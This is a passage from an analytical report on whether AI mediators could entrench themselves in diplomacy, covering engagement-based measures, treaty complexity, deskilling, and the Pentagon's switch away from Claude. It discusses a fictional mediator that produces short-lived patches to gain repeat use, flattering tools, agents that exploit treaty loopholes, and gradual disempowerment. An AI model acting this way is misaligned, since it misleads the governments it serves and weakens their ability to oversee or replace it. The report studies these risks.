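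A further test compared TACTIC with a copy that kept no memory between runs. Over 20 runs, the full system learned from the outcomes of earlier deals and its index rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while the copy without memory reached 65.2. An AI system can therefore learn from results, at least in a simulation where a researcher can repeat the same five years as often as needed. All the language models in the test were versions of GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. Kong and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the winning system.

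*TRADEVERSE* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) tested six language models on 1,170 real complaints about trade measures, taken from World Trade Organization (WTO) records from 1995 to 2026, with the countries' names hidden. The models identified the country answering the complaint in 81 to 93 per cent of cases, but were clearly better at this for Western countries. When they had to write that country's final statement, they produced fluent, suitably diplomatic text that shared little specific content with the real one. An AI mediator with the same weaknesses might imitate how a delegation sounds but fail to predict what it will concede, and might be least accurate about small non-Western states.

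The WTO records also show roughly how often disputes return without an AI mediator. China complained about Türkiye's tariffs on electric vehicles in April 2023, October 2023 and March 2024. On average, the complaints in the collection came up at 5.9 meetings over two and a half years, and one came up at 52. The average is too high for trade complaints in general, because Banerjee and Dasgupta left out any that came up only once. Even so, a mediator whose disputes kept returning would not look unusual in this setting.

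### What each system is judged by

Whether a measure would reward the Corrupt Mediator's behaviour depends on when somebody takes it and what it counts:

| System | Main measures | Would the fictional mediator score well? |
|---|---|---|
| StateChat | Continued use, and users' own estimates of time saved | Yes |
| Balakrishnan's assistant | His own satisfaction | Yes |
| Strategic Headwinds | Predicted agreement of the parties | Yes, if vague terms look acceptable |
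| Remesh in Libya | Number and variety of people consulted | Does not apply, since it settles no disputes |
| Habermas Machine | Predicted approval by participants | Yes, if participants like vague terms |
| Pre-mediation system | Trust, confidence and accuracy about preferences | Yes on trust and confidence |
| TradeWar | Agreement reached, and economic results afterwards | Yes on agreement, but not on results if trade falls |
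| TRADEVERSE | Accuracy, and likeness to real statements | Does not apply, since it tests understanding |

None of these systems is judged mainly by how long a settlement lasts. TradeWar comes closest, because it checks what a deal has achieved some time after it is signed.

Continued use most directly rewards Mediation.AI, the fictional mediator. In FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*, Kelly Fletcher, the department's chief information officer, describes checking how much an embassy uses StateChat after a training session, and says use "grows by, you know, orders of magnitude". This is a sensible way to check whether the training worked, but using it to measure whether StateChat helps diplomacy would repeat Mediation.AI's mistake. The department also asks about time saved. Because it led the development of StateChat itself, it has no sales to gain from extra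 sessions.

Counting agreements has a similar fault. In the earlier example of quick patches, one dispute would eventually lead to five signed agreements, whereas a durable settlement would produce one. A vendor that advertised its number of settlements would be counting failed agreements as successes. The percentage of talks that end in agreement is a better measure because repeat business does not raise it, but it still counts a patch and a lasting settlement equally.

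Judging these systems by user satisfaction is also risky. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that people may prefer validation to challenge and agreement to useful disagreement. They want developers to judge AI for public deliberation by the quality of the discussion rather than by engagement. Their argument is about democratic debate and is not based on an experiment with diplomats, but the flattering pre-mediation system shows the same tension between validating people and challenging them.

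Of these measures, only durability would clearly count against the fictional mediator. It is still an imperfect measure, because an unfair treaty can last for decades when the weaker state cannot get out of it.

There is no public evidence that anyone trains a deployed diplomatic tool on governments' engagement. CSIS trained Strategic Headwinds on treaties and news, and Balakrishnan assembled his assistant from existing software. StateChat runs on general-purpose models. According to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, the State Department replaced Anthropic's Claude with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after the president ordered an end to Anthropic's contracts. Any tendencies these models acquired from consumer feedback would be a side effect of training for other customers. On present evidence, claim 1 is false for every diplomatic tool whose design is publicly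 known in any detail, and unresolved for the rest.

### The shortage of independent tests

Pozniak and Sania tried to find out how much research evaluates AI for foreign policy. They assembled records of papers on AI and related subjects from 2018 to April 2026 and screened 79,954 of them, mostly by title and abstract. Keyword searches picked out 1,370 candidates, which the researchers classified with the help of language models and then checked. They also examined 500 of the records that the search would have excluded and found no relevant papers.

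Twelve papers remained, or about 0.015 per cent of the total. Only five evaluated AI on real-world questions of foreign policy or war. They covered military decision support, war games, escalation, territorial disputes, and the balance between interests and ethics in international events. Judging by these subjects, none of the five tested an AI mediator between governments. The other seven papers used games such as *Diplomacy*, in which players negotiate alliances on a map of Europe. A wider group of 413 papers dealt with related topics such as cyber operations and general bargaining.

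Pozniak and Sania found that simulations rarely cover how long agreed terms last. They also note that researchers can test systems on very few real negotiations, because states keep the records secret. They suggest comparing officials working alone, models working alone, and the two together, partly to see whether people come to rely on the model too much. The comparison could begin with a small task, such as finding the ambiguous clauses in an old treaty whose later disputes are documented.

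The count probably misses some work. A relevant paper might not mention foreign policy in its title or abstract, and the search ended before some of the newer benchmarks appeared. Governments and vendors may also run classified tests. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge this, but point out that vendors have commercial reasons to hide failures and states have strategic reasons to hide which tools they use. A ministry that wanted to know how another country's AI mediator had performed would probably have to ask the vendor.

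## Whether AI makes agreements harder to manage

Trade agreements and national laws had been growing longer for decades before language models could draft them. According to Claim 4, an AI mediator would make agreements more complex still, and in Critch and Russell's story this complexity makes governments dependent on the software. Evidence from American courts suggests that AI is adding to the legal text that institutions have to read. But whether complex text ties a government to one supplier depends largely on who holds the tools and records needed to read it.

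### Four measures of complexity

An agreement can be complex because it is long, contains many obligations, makes many exceptions, or has provisions that refer to one another or to other treaties. It can have one of these features without the others. An official can look up one tariff rate in a forty-page list without reading the rest, but may find a two-page fisheries deal harder to apply if every quota in it is "subject to" three other treaties.

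*Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code* (Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues, 2025) covers American federal statutes from 1926 to 2023. It counts words, levels of subdivision, and references from one broad subject area, such as customs duties, to another. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a study of Greek legislation, also counts exceptions. It scores each law from 1 to 10 by counting phrases such as "notwithstanding" and "subject to" and references to other statutes.

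Among 1,660 Greek laws from 2019 to 2025, those that used the language of simplification mostly scored above 5 for complexity, probably because such reforms amend or consolidate several older laws and have to refer to them. A law that replaces five others could therefore score as complex while leaving citizens with less to read.

### Growth before AI

The average trade agreement is about ten times as long as it was 25 years earlier, according to *Text-as-Data Analysis of Trade Agreements*, a project of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. Agreements now cover much more than tariffs. Mattoo, Rocha and Ruta compiled World Bank data on 18 policy areas and found that the number of commitments had risen, particularly since the 2000s, and that regulatory requirements had risen with them. Trade agreements had already brought average tariffs below 5 per cent for more than two-thirds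 of countries, which may be why negotiators turned to other subjects.

National law has grown too. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020) reports that federal statutes in both the United States and Germany were more than 1.5 times as long in 2018 as in 1994. Agencies also write detailed rules, called regulations, and *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021) finds that these increasingly dominate the American system, while statutes still dominate the German one. Anyone measuring treaties would similarly need to include the annexes and committee decisions that governments add after signing.

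Treaties also overlap. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of agreements that cover the same subject, with none taking priority. A shipment of genetically modified maize, for example, can fall under both the World Trade Organization's rules on food safety and the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which gives governments more room for precaution. *Text-as-data analysis of preferential trade agreements* counts at least 291 preferential trade agreements in force, many of them hundreds of pages long.

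More states join each treaty as well. *What does Network Analysis teach us about International Environmental Cooperation?* (2021) puts the average number of signatories to an environmental treaty at 4 in 1948 and 31 in 2015. Four signatories form 6 pairs of states that might disagree over the text, and 31 form 465.

### How AI could add to the growth

AI makes drafting cheaper, but this doesn't necessarily make agreements longer. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, uses the example of two people trading a used van. They can pay a lawyer to write down who bears the cost of each possible fault, or leave gaps and argue later. Each extra clause costs more to write than the last and prevents a less important dispute, so they stop when the next clause would cost more than it saves. AI makes clauses cheaper to write, which favours a fuller contract, but it also makes arguing in court cheaper,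 which favours leaving gaps. Thompson concludes that the net effect is uncertain.

For governments, the second effect could be strong. They deal with each other for decades and can renegotiate, so they have less need to foresee everything. If software can settle any later dispute within a day, negotiators have even less reason to try to anticipate problems. They might sign a short agreement and let it grow one patch at a time. Suppose a mediator settles a dispute over herring by exempting boats under 12 metres. A year later the two sides disagree about boats that owners have shortened, and the next patch adds an exception to the exemption. This could happen even if the vendor had trained the mediator purely to be useful.

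Preference training may also make AI text longer. People comparing two AI answers tend to favour the longer one, even when it is no better, so a model trained on their choices can learn to write more than necessary. But AI legal text isn't always longer than a lawyer's. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which AI-written complaints were nearly as convincing as lawyers' and generally shorter and less detailed.

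Models can also produce provisions that are hard to interpret because they are new. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), researchers had six families of models propose constitutions. Each family favoured a different mix of clauses, and some clauses had no direct counterpart in human law. The researchers see this as promising, since human drafters could refine the results. But officials interpreting such a clause in a treaty would have no earlier disputes to consult. Such drafting tools may soon be common. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) notes that the European Union has begun assessing AI for its legislation-editing software.

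AI could make agreements longer by helping one government find loopholes and the other draft clauses to close them. Suppose one government's software finds that a tariff on bicycles doesn't cover bicycles shipped without pedals. The other government's software drafts a clause on incomplete bicycles, with an exception for spare parts, and the first government's software starts searching that exception for another loophole. People have always done this, but AI could shorten each round from years to weeks. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that AI agents may exploit loopholes with or without orders from a state, and proposes building agents that refuse to breach a designated treaty. Such agents would prevent plain violations, but they would do less to prevent the use of loopholes, where the wording appears to permit the conduct, unless they also considered the treaty's purpose.

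### More text in American courts

American federal courts allow people to bring civil cases without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that the share of non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party rose from a long-run average of about 11 per cent to 16.8 per cent in fiscal year 2025. The share rose mainly in areas such as consumer credit, where the main task is to write a well-organised account of events, and hardly at all in patent and securities cases.

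Self-represented cases also produced more paperwork. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of motions, responses, orders and other entries from the first 180 days of these cases was 158 per cent above the pre-AI average for each court. Shah and Levy ran AI-detection software on a sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a case. It flagged 1 per cent of complaints from 2023 and 18 per cent from early 2026.

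Shah and Levy do not claim to prove that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that the increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT and while household debts were growing. It also questions the detection software, because the accuracy benchmark Shah and Levy cite did not cover legal text. In their sample, though, the software flagged only one of 800 pre-AI complaints.

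Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners as a comparison group. Across 89 court districts, self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more among other litigants than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier upward trend. This comparison helps rule out causes that affected both groups, such as changes in how courts kept records, but not household debt, which would affect people outside prison far more.

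The extra text does not seem to be better. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used features of style, such as unusually even sentence lengths, to flag complaints as probably AI-assisted. Among complaints written without a standard form, the flagged ones had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Yet among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61 per cent of the flagged complaints and 54 per cent of the others. Flagged complaints on the courts' standard forms contained fewer citations than unflagged ones. Standard forms may therefore limit this kind of padding, although people who choose a form may differ from people who don't.

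Lovén (2026) offers a general explanation in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*: AI reduces the effort of producing plausible text faster than the effort of checking it. A federal court can't decline to hear cases just because it has too many, but a treaty delegation can refuse to discuss a 300-page draft until the other side shortens it. The court evidence therefore supports the idea that AI can swamp a reader with text, but it doesn't show that two governments would agree to sign more of it.

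### Why checking grows faster than length

Suppose an official has to make sure that no two provisions of an agreement conflict. An agreement with n provisions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That makes 1,225 pairs for 50 provisions and 19,900 for 200, so four times the length means about sixteen times as many pairs. Most pairs have nothing to do with each other. The table shows how many need checking if 5 per cent of all pairs interact, and how many if each provision interacts with the same number of others however long the agreement gets:

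| Provisions | All pairs | Pairs to check if 5% interact | Pairs to check if each provision interacts with 2.45 others on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 61 | 61 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 248 | 123 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 995 | 245 |

A team that can check 200 pairs before the signing date could handle 89 provisions at the 5 per cent rate. With 90, it would need software, more staff or more time. If each provision interacts with a fixed number of others, the limit is 163 provisions. National law gives some idea of which pattern is more realistic. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* reports that cross-references in American law grew at the same rate as the number of words, which resembles the last column, while those in German law grew faster than the number of words. Both counts include only the connections that drafters noticed and wrote down.

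These limits assume the team already knows which pairs interact. If it had to examine every pair to find out, it could handle only 20 provisions. Cross-references raise an agreement's complexity score, but a complete and accurate list of them would let the same team manage an agreement more than four times as long.

The workload also depends on whether the team has followed the agreement from the start. Adding ten provisions to an existing 190 creates 1,945 new pairs, of which about 97 interact at the 5 per cent rate. A team that had already checked the rest could handle these without software, while a team new to the file would have to work through all 995 interactions in the agreement. Each patch also takes more work as the text grows, because one new exception creates two or three interactions in an agreement with 50 provisions and ten in an agreement with 200.

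Software would still leave some of the work to people. Banerjee and Dasgupta asked models which product categories a trade complaint concerned, and the models tended to list too many. The most precise model found 64 per cent of the correct categories, and 63 per cent of the categories it named were correct. If a tool did equally well at finding the 995 interacting pairs, it would flag about 1,000 pairs and miss some 360 real ones, and people would have to discard nearly 400 false alarms. Finding conflicts in a treaty is a different task, and a specialised tool might do much better. But legal work with many steps is still difficult for AI. Zhang and colleagues report an October 2026 evaluation in which the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in a benchmark for legal agents.

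### What detail and exceptions are good for

A longer agreement can save work later. In Thompson's analysis, a fuller contract leads to fewer disputes, and the benefit is greatest where any single gap would be expensive, as in a major construction project. Two states building a dam on a shared river are in a similar position. Forty pages on how much water to release in a drought could prevent years of argument, and the engineers on both sides would probably prefer that detail to a promise of "equitable use".

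Exceptions can keep states in a treaty. For example, World Trade Organization rules let a member temporarily restrict imports if a sudden surge seriously injures a domestic industry. Without that exception, a government under pressure from steelworkers might have to choose between breaking the rules and leaving the organisation. A rise in the number of exceptions is therefore weak evidence for claim 4 by itself. The evidence would be stronger if the exceptions repeatedly led to disputes over what they mean.

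AI can also make existing texts easier to use. Jeong and colleagues used a language model to correct errors that earlier software had made in scanned editions of the US Code, such as "Sienators" for "Senators", so that researchers could search nearly a century of law. A ministry could use similar tools to compare a draft with the previous version, or to list every clause that depends on a particular tariff. A mediator could propose deleting exceptions that no longer serve a purpose. A test of claim 4 should therefore count the provisions that a mediator removes as well as those it adds.

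### When complexity leads to dependence

Complexity can give a government a reason to build its own means of reading treaties. Zhang and colleagues model how a company decides whether to do legal work itself. If outside work costs p per task, and in-house work costs c per task plus a fixed F each year for knowledge and oversight, in-house work is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds

F/(p − c)

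Suppose a ministry pays $5,000 for each outside check of an interacting pair, while in-house checks cost $2,000 each plus a fixed $900,000 a year. In-house checking becomes cheaper above 300 checks a year. With 61 checks a year the ministry should buy them, and with 995 it would save about $2 million by doing them itself. A small state with few treaties might never reach the threshold, and cheaper outside software would raise it. Organisations also do not always respond to costs this way. Zhang and colleagues found no clear shift of American lawyers towards client companies after 2022.

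Suppose two ministries have signed the same 200-provision treaty, which neither can check without software. One holds the full text, a list of which provisions interact, and the records explaining why negotiators added each exception, so it can give all of this to another vendor's software. The other puts its questions to the mediator and receives answers, but the list and the records stay in the vendor's system, so it depends on that vendor.

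The records of a negotiation can matter as much as the treaty's text, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to consult preparatory work when the wording is unclear. If the parties negotiated through an AI mediator, its vendor may hold the best evidence of what they meant. A contract could require the vendor to hand over the drafts, the session records and the list of interactions after each round, in a format that other software can read.

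Even then, complexity would make switching suppliers expensive. A new supplier would have to check all 995 interacting pairs, while the existing one would need to check only the latest additions. The ministry could spread this cost over time by having a second tool track the agreement from the start. *Can AI agents make law?* suggests combining different models so that one can compensate for another's blind spots, although this requires more data and computing. A second tool built on the same model as the mediator would be a poor check because it might misread the same clauses.

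So complexity alone can make a government need software, and it raises the cost of changing supplier. It leads to the dependence in the Corrupt Mediator story when the supplier also controls the records and the only practical way to read them. A ministry could test for this dependence by giving a rival tool every record it holds on one treaty and asking both systems what the government has promised. If the rival tool can't answer because essential records are missing, the ministry has already lost control of those records.

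## How reliance on AI can reduce what a government can do itself

Claim 5, that governments lose the capacity to negotiate without the system, could come true even if the tool is honest and accurate, because people lose skills they don't practise. A ministry can hold every record of a treaty and still be unable to use those records if nobody on its staff has ever negotiated a treaty.

### How capacity can fall while output rises

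A hypothetical treaty office has eight experienced lawyers and eight juniors, who each need eight years of practice before they can lead a negotiation. Every year one experienced lawyer retires, the longest-serving junior takes their place, and the office recruits one graduate. When the office buys an AI tool that writes first drafts, its output doubles and it stops recruiting.

Nothing seems wrong for eight years, because the juniors already in post keep getting promoted. The first vacancy that nobody can fill comes in year 9. If the office starts recruiting again that year, its new graduate won't be ready until year 17, a year after the last experienced lawyer retires.

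The real decline may start sooner, because those juniors may not be learning much. A junior who drafts a fisheries clause has to look up what earlier treaties promised, choose between "shall" and "should", and guess how the other side will read the result. A senior colleague then corrects the draft and explains the changes, which teaches the junior to recognise a bad clause. A junior who starts from a competent AI draft misses most of these corrections, but may still look more productive than earlier recruits.

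Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official who refuses to see any work their team hasn't run through AI at least once. The official reasonably wants staff to learn to use AI. Also requiring juniors to write some drafts without it would protect their ability to write unaided.

Institutional memory is an organisation's knowledge of what it did before and why. An official who wrote the briefing for a herring negotiation remembers that the exemption for small boats was a favour to one coastal region. If software writes the briefing, the official may never learn this. A few years later, when everyone involved has moved to another post, the ministry can find the exemption faster than before, but nobody there knows whether it would be safe to trade away.

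Reviewers miss more errors whenever output grows faster than the time available for review. In an invented example, a reviewer has 40 hours a week to check ten drafts, each containing one serious error. With four hours for each draft, she catches eight of the ten errors. AI then raises the number of drafts to 30, which leaves her 80 minutes for each, and she catches only half the errors, so the number she misses rises from 2 to 15. Even if AI drafts contained half as many errors, 7 or 8 would get through.

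Changing vendors gets harder as an AI tool becomes more convenient. A ministry that uses AI only through a chat window can try another vendor the same afternoon. If it connects the tool to its archive, its translation service and the system ministers use to approve texts, its staff work faster, but a new vendor has to rebuild and test all three connections.

### Evidence that people lose skills

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in the Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, studied four Polish centres that had started using AI during colonoscopies to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced the tool. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to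 22.4 per cent of 648. The doctors were experienced, so a failure to learn the skill in the first place does not explain the drop.

But the study was observational, and the introduction of AI was not the only change. The centres carried out more examinations in the later period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was also below the earlier rate. Something other than lost skill may therefore have lowered the later rates both with and without AI. The study is still unusually relevant to claim 5 because it measured how skilled people performed without a tool they had become used to.

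Experiments on learning provide stronger evidence of cause. Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise maths with an ordinary chatbot, a version designed to give hints, or no AI. During practice, the ordinary-chatbot group scored 48 per cent higher than the no-AI group, and the hint group scored 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, the ordinary-chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the no-AI group, while the hint group did about as well as the no-AI group.

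In an experiment published by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but the difference could be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. Both experiments covered short periods and people new to the material, so the results are more relevant to a ministry's recruits than to its ambassadors.

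There is also evidence that using AI can build workers' skills. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who received suggested replies from an AI system. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced gained most. When the system went down unexpectedly, agents who had used it still did better than they had before it arrived, because they had learned from it.

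Customer support agents see similar problems many times a day and soon find out whether an answer worked, whereas a treaty lawyer may draft a river-sharing clause once in ten years and never hear how it turned out. Ministry staff are therefore likely to learn something from AI about routine correspondence but much less about negotiation, unless the tool explains its choices and makes them attempt the work themselves.

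Developers have paid little attention to deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the technical documents of seven leading model families from 2022 to 2025 and found that deskilling received far less attention than toxic content, cyberattacks or factual errors. They found no papers on it at the main AI conferences they examined. The search relied on keywords, so it may have missed some work. They suggest deskilling is neglected partly because damage to people's thinking is harder to identify than a harmful text or image, and checking for it may mean following a person across many conversations.

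Chalkidis and Søgaard recommend feedback that makes users think critically. They also want developers to promote "disengagement", though they see no commercial reason for companies to do so. A vendor that optimised its AI for usage would have even less reason to build a mode that taught officials to do their work without AI.

### What government trials measured

Governments have mostly tested whether AI saves time. In late 2024 the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82 per cent said they would not want to go back to working without it, which shows that they liked the tool but not that they depended on it.

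The UK's Department for Business and Trade ran its own Copilot trial in the same period. Officials saved time on writing and summarising, but some data analysis took longer and came out worse. The department did not find robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes a four-week pilot with 34 developers in Utah state agencies, 71 per cent of whom reported saving at least 20 hours. That figure comes from Anthropic, which sold the tool. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home.

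None of these results suggests that officials became less able, but none of the trials tested for it, and the treaty office in the earlier example would easily have passed a three-month trial. A trial could test for deskilling with little extra work by giving officials who had the tool and a group who did not the same short task, to be done without AI, at the beginning and end.

### Consultants as a precedent

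Governments have long paid outsiders to do work their own staff could have learned to do. In 2020 Lord Agnew, a British minister responsible for government efficiency, wrote in a leaked letter that reliance on consultants "infantilises" the civil service because it deprives able officials of the most challenging work. Mazzucato and Collington (2023) argue in The Big Con that governments learn by doing, and so become less capable when they outsource work.

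The closest we have to a measurement of this effect comes from English hospitals. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) examined 120 hospital trusts over four years and found that higher spending on management consultants was associated with lower efficiency. In a follow-up, Sturdy and colleagues (2022) argued that consultancy tends to inflate demand for itself. This can happen without deceit, since a consultant who knows a hospital well is the obvious person to hire for the next project. The data can't fully separate cause from effect, because a hospital in difficulty has more reason to hire consultants.

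Relying on AI could weaken a department's own abilities more than relying on consultants does, because consultants' fees limit how much work it gives them, while it can afford to give AI almost everything. But AI could also help a department keep knowledge that it would lose with consultants. A team of consultants takes its experience away when it leaves, whereas software can leave a full written record if the contract requires one. Officials can also ask an AI tool to explain a clause at any hour without paying for another day's work.

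### Replacing one supplier at the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense had to replace an AI supplier by a deadline. The department had used Anthropic's Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. The dispute arose because the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

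On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave his department six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude. On 3 March he formally determined that the company was a supply-chain risk, and the department's chief information officer then ordered all of the company's products removed within 180 days, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts.

The removal ran past Hegseth's deadline. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models. He said everything on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved "months ago". The department did not announce that it had stopped using Anthropic's products until 5 October, more than seven months after Hegseth's order and over a month after the deadline.

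*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, makes the change look harder than Michael did. Its sources said that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude had been embedded in Maven. The two accounts of Maven are hard to reconcile. Michael had a reason to present the change as smooth, and several of the BBC's sources were anonymous.

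Claude took so long to remove partly because it was inside another company's product, Maven, which Palantir runs. Analysts used Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage, then fed these into Claude and other models to identify possible targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove.

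It was also unclear what counted as removing a supplier's model. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, government lawyers told a court that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under one of the two statutes involved would not by itself stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. A department can therefore stop using a supplier's model and still run code that the model wrote.

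None of these accounts includes the cost of the replacement. Michael said that users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, so the department may have ended up with better tools. He also said its earlier reliance on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. On this evidence, lock-in at the Pentagon caused months of delay, with some staff still using the old tool during a war, but did not make leaving impossible.

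A foreign ministry would probably find it harder to replace a treaty mediator. The Pentagon had an enormous budget, leaders determined to make the change, and contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. It could also act alone, whereas a ministry that wanted a new mediator halfway through a negotiation would need the other government to accept the replacement.

The dispute was also about who decides what a government's tools will do. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude, and held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. In August a judge in California had set aside a parallel designation under a different statute,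 because that statute requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary and Anthropic had enforced its contract terms in good faith.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised the California decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic held that its limits guarded against serious abuses. The two sides were still arguing about who would set the limits when the department already relied on the tool.

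Anthropic's business kept growing elsewhere in government. Under an agreement announced on 27 October, federal, state and local bodies get a 40 per cent discount and pay according to how much they use Claude. This replaces an offer of $1 per user for eligible federal agencies. There is no minimum spend, so agencies can leave. But an agency that built its routines around Claude when it was nearly free will now have to decide whether those routines are worth the new price.

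### Do AI systems weaken institutions by design?

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, make a broader claim than claim 5. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the free press. They argue that the design of AI makes it easy to hand over thinking, skip steps in a decision and avoid other people. In their view, this erodes expertise, removes the moments when somebody might object, and isolates people.

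For a foreign ministry, the second of these effects may matter most. A draft treaty normally passes through the legal, trade and defence departments, and an official in any of them can stop it. If software reconciles their positions in an hour, the ministry saves three weeks, but the departments don't discuss the draft with each other. A naval officer then has no chance to mention, for example, that a proposed boundary runs through a submarine exercise area.

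*Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) discusses how AI can undermine expertise whether it is accurate or inaccurate. An accurate tool gives staff little reason to practise, and checking an inaccurate one requires the expertise they are losing. The paper also discusses building tools for particular institutions instead of using general ones everywhere. For example, a ministry's own drafting tool could withhold its version of a clause until the official had written one.

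Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, responded to the claim that AI is destroying institutions by asking what AI is being compared with. He argues that comparing it with a competent lawyer is unfair, because many people who consult AI about a legal problem would otherwise have no help. Paul Horwitz, reviewing both papers for Jotwell, thinks this reply partly misses the point, because Hartzog and Silbey are concerned with institutions as social processes and not just with what institutions produce. But he doubts that AI began the decline. He thinks commitment to institutional roles and rules had weakened years earlier, and that AI is speeding up the decline.

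*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could eventually leave humanity without its influence over the economy, culture and the state. Governments serve people partly because people vote, and partly because governments need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI supplied the revenue, labour and security forces, governments would need people less and so have less reason to serve them. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and need their citizens' cooperation less.

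This differs from claim 5 because a government in their scenario might be more capable than any before it but have less reason to listen to the public. Both arguments apply when politicians keep the formal power to decide but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers invest less in learning a task once people expect AI to take it over. This makes the takeover more likely and more necessary. A treaty office could do the same by cutting recruitment because of what it expects AI to do in five years. If the tools then disappointed, the office would lack both the lawyers it needed and software that could do their work.

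Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing this process would not be enough to stop it, because those who resist will lose to those who don't. They add that pressure in one area spreads to others, as when companies use their profits to influence policy. Competition does not always favour the more automated side, though, since a ministry that can keep negotiating through an AI outage has an advantage over one that can't. Their argument is based on incentives, and they do not measure how quickly the process would happen.

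Outsiders' use of AI can also reduce a government's capacity. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a 2026 working draft, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out that public bodies have relied on the effort of writing an appeal or a records request to keep the number they receive manageable. After the 2020 election, activists flooded local election offices with requests, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections to finding documents. The activists did this without modern AI, which can write such requests with almost no effort from the sender.

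An office can build up a large backlog even if it receives only slightly more submissions than it can process. If it can process 100 a week and receives 110, it ends the year with a backlog of 520, or more than five weeks' work. It could use AI to sort them, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that errors in the sorting would then determine who gets heard. The office would also have come to need AI because other people were using it. Harmful A/B Testing describes a similar effect on X-corp's users, but the office's need can arise without anyone optimising for anything.

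Most of these arguments would hold for a tool trained only to be accurate:

| Argument | Does it need engagement optimisation? | What engagement optimisation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lose skills they don't practise | No | A reason for the vendor not to build tools that teach |
| AI erodes expertise and cuts decisions short | No | Answers that discourage officials from asking a colleague |
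| AI isolates people | Not entirely | Flattery that makes the tool pleasanter than colleagues |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Stronger pursuit of incentives that already harm people |
| AI-written submissions swamp agencies | No | Prompts encouraging users to appeal again |
| A government cannot easily change supplier | No | A motive to make leaving harder |

A government that bought only from vendors who ignored engagement would therefore still have to protect its own skills.

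### Could AI strengthen small delegations?

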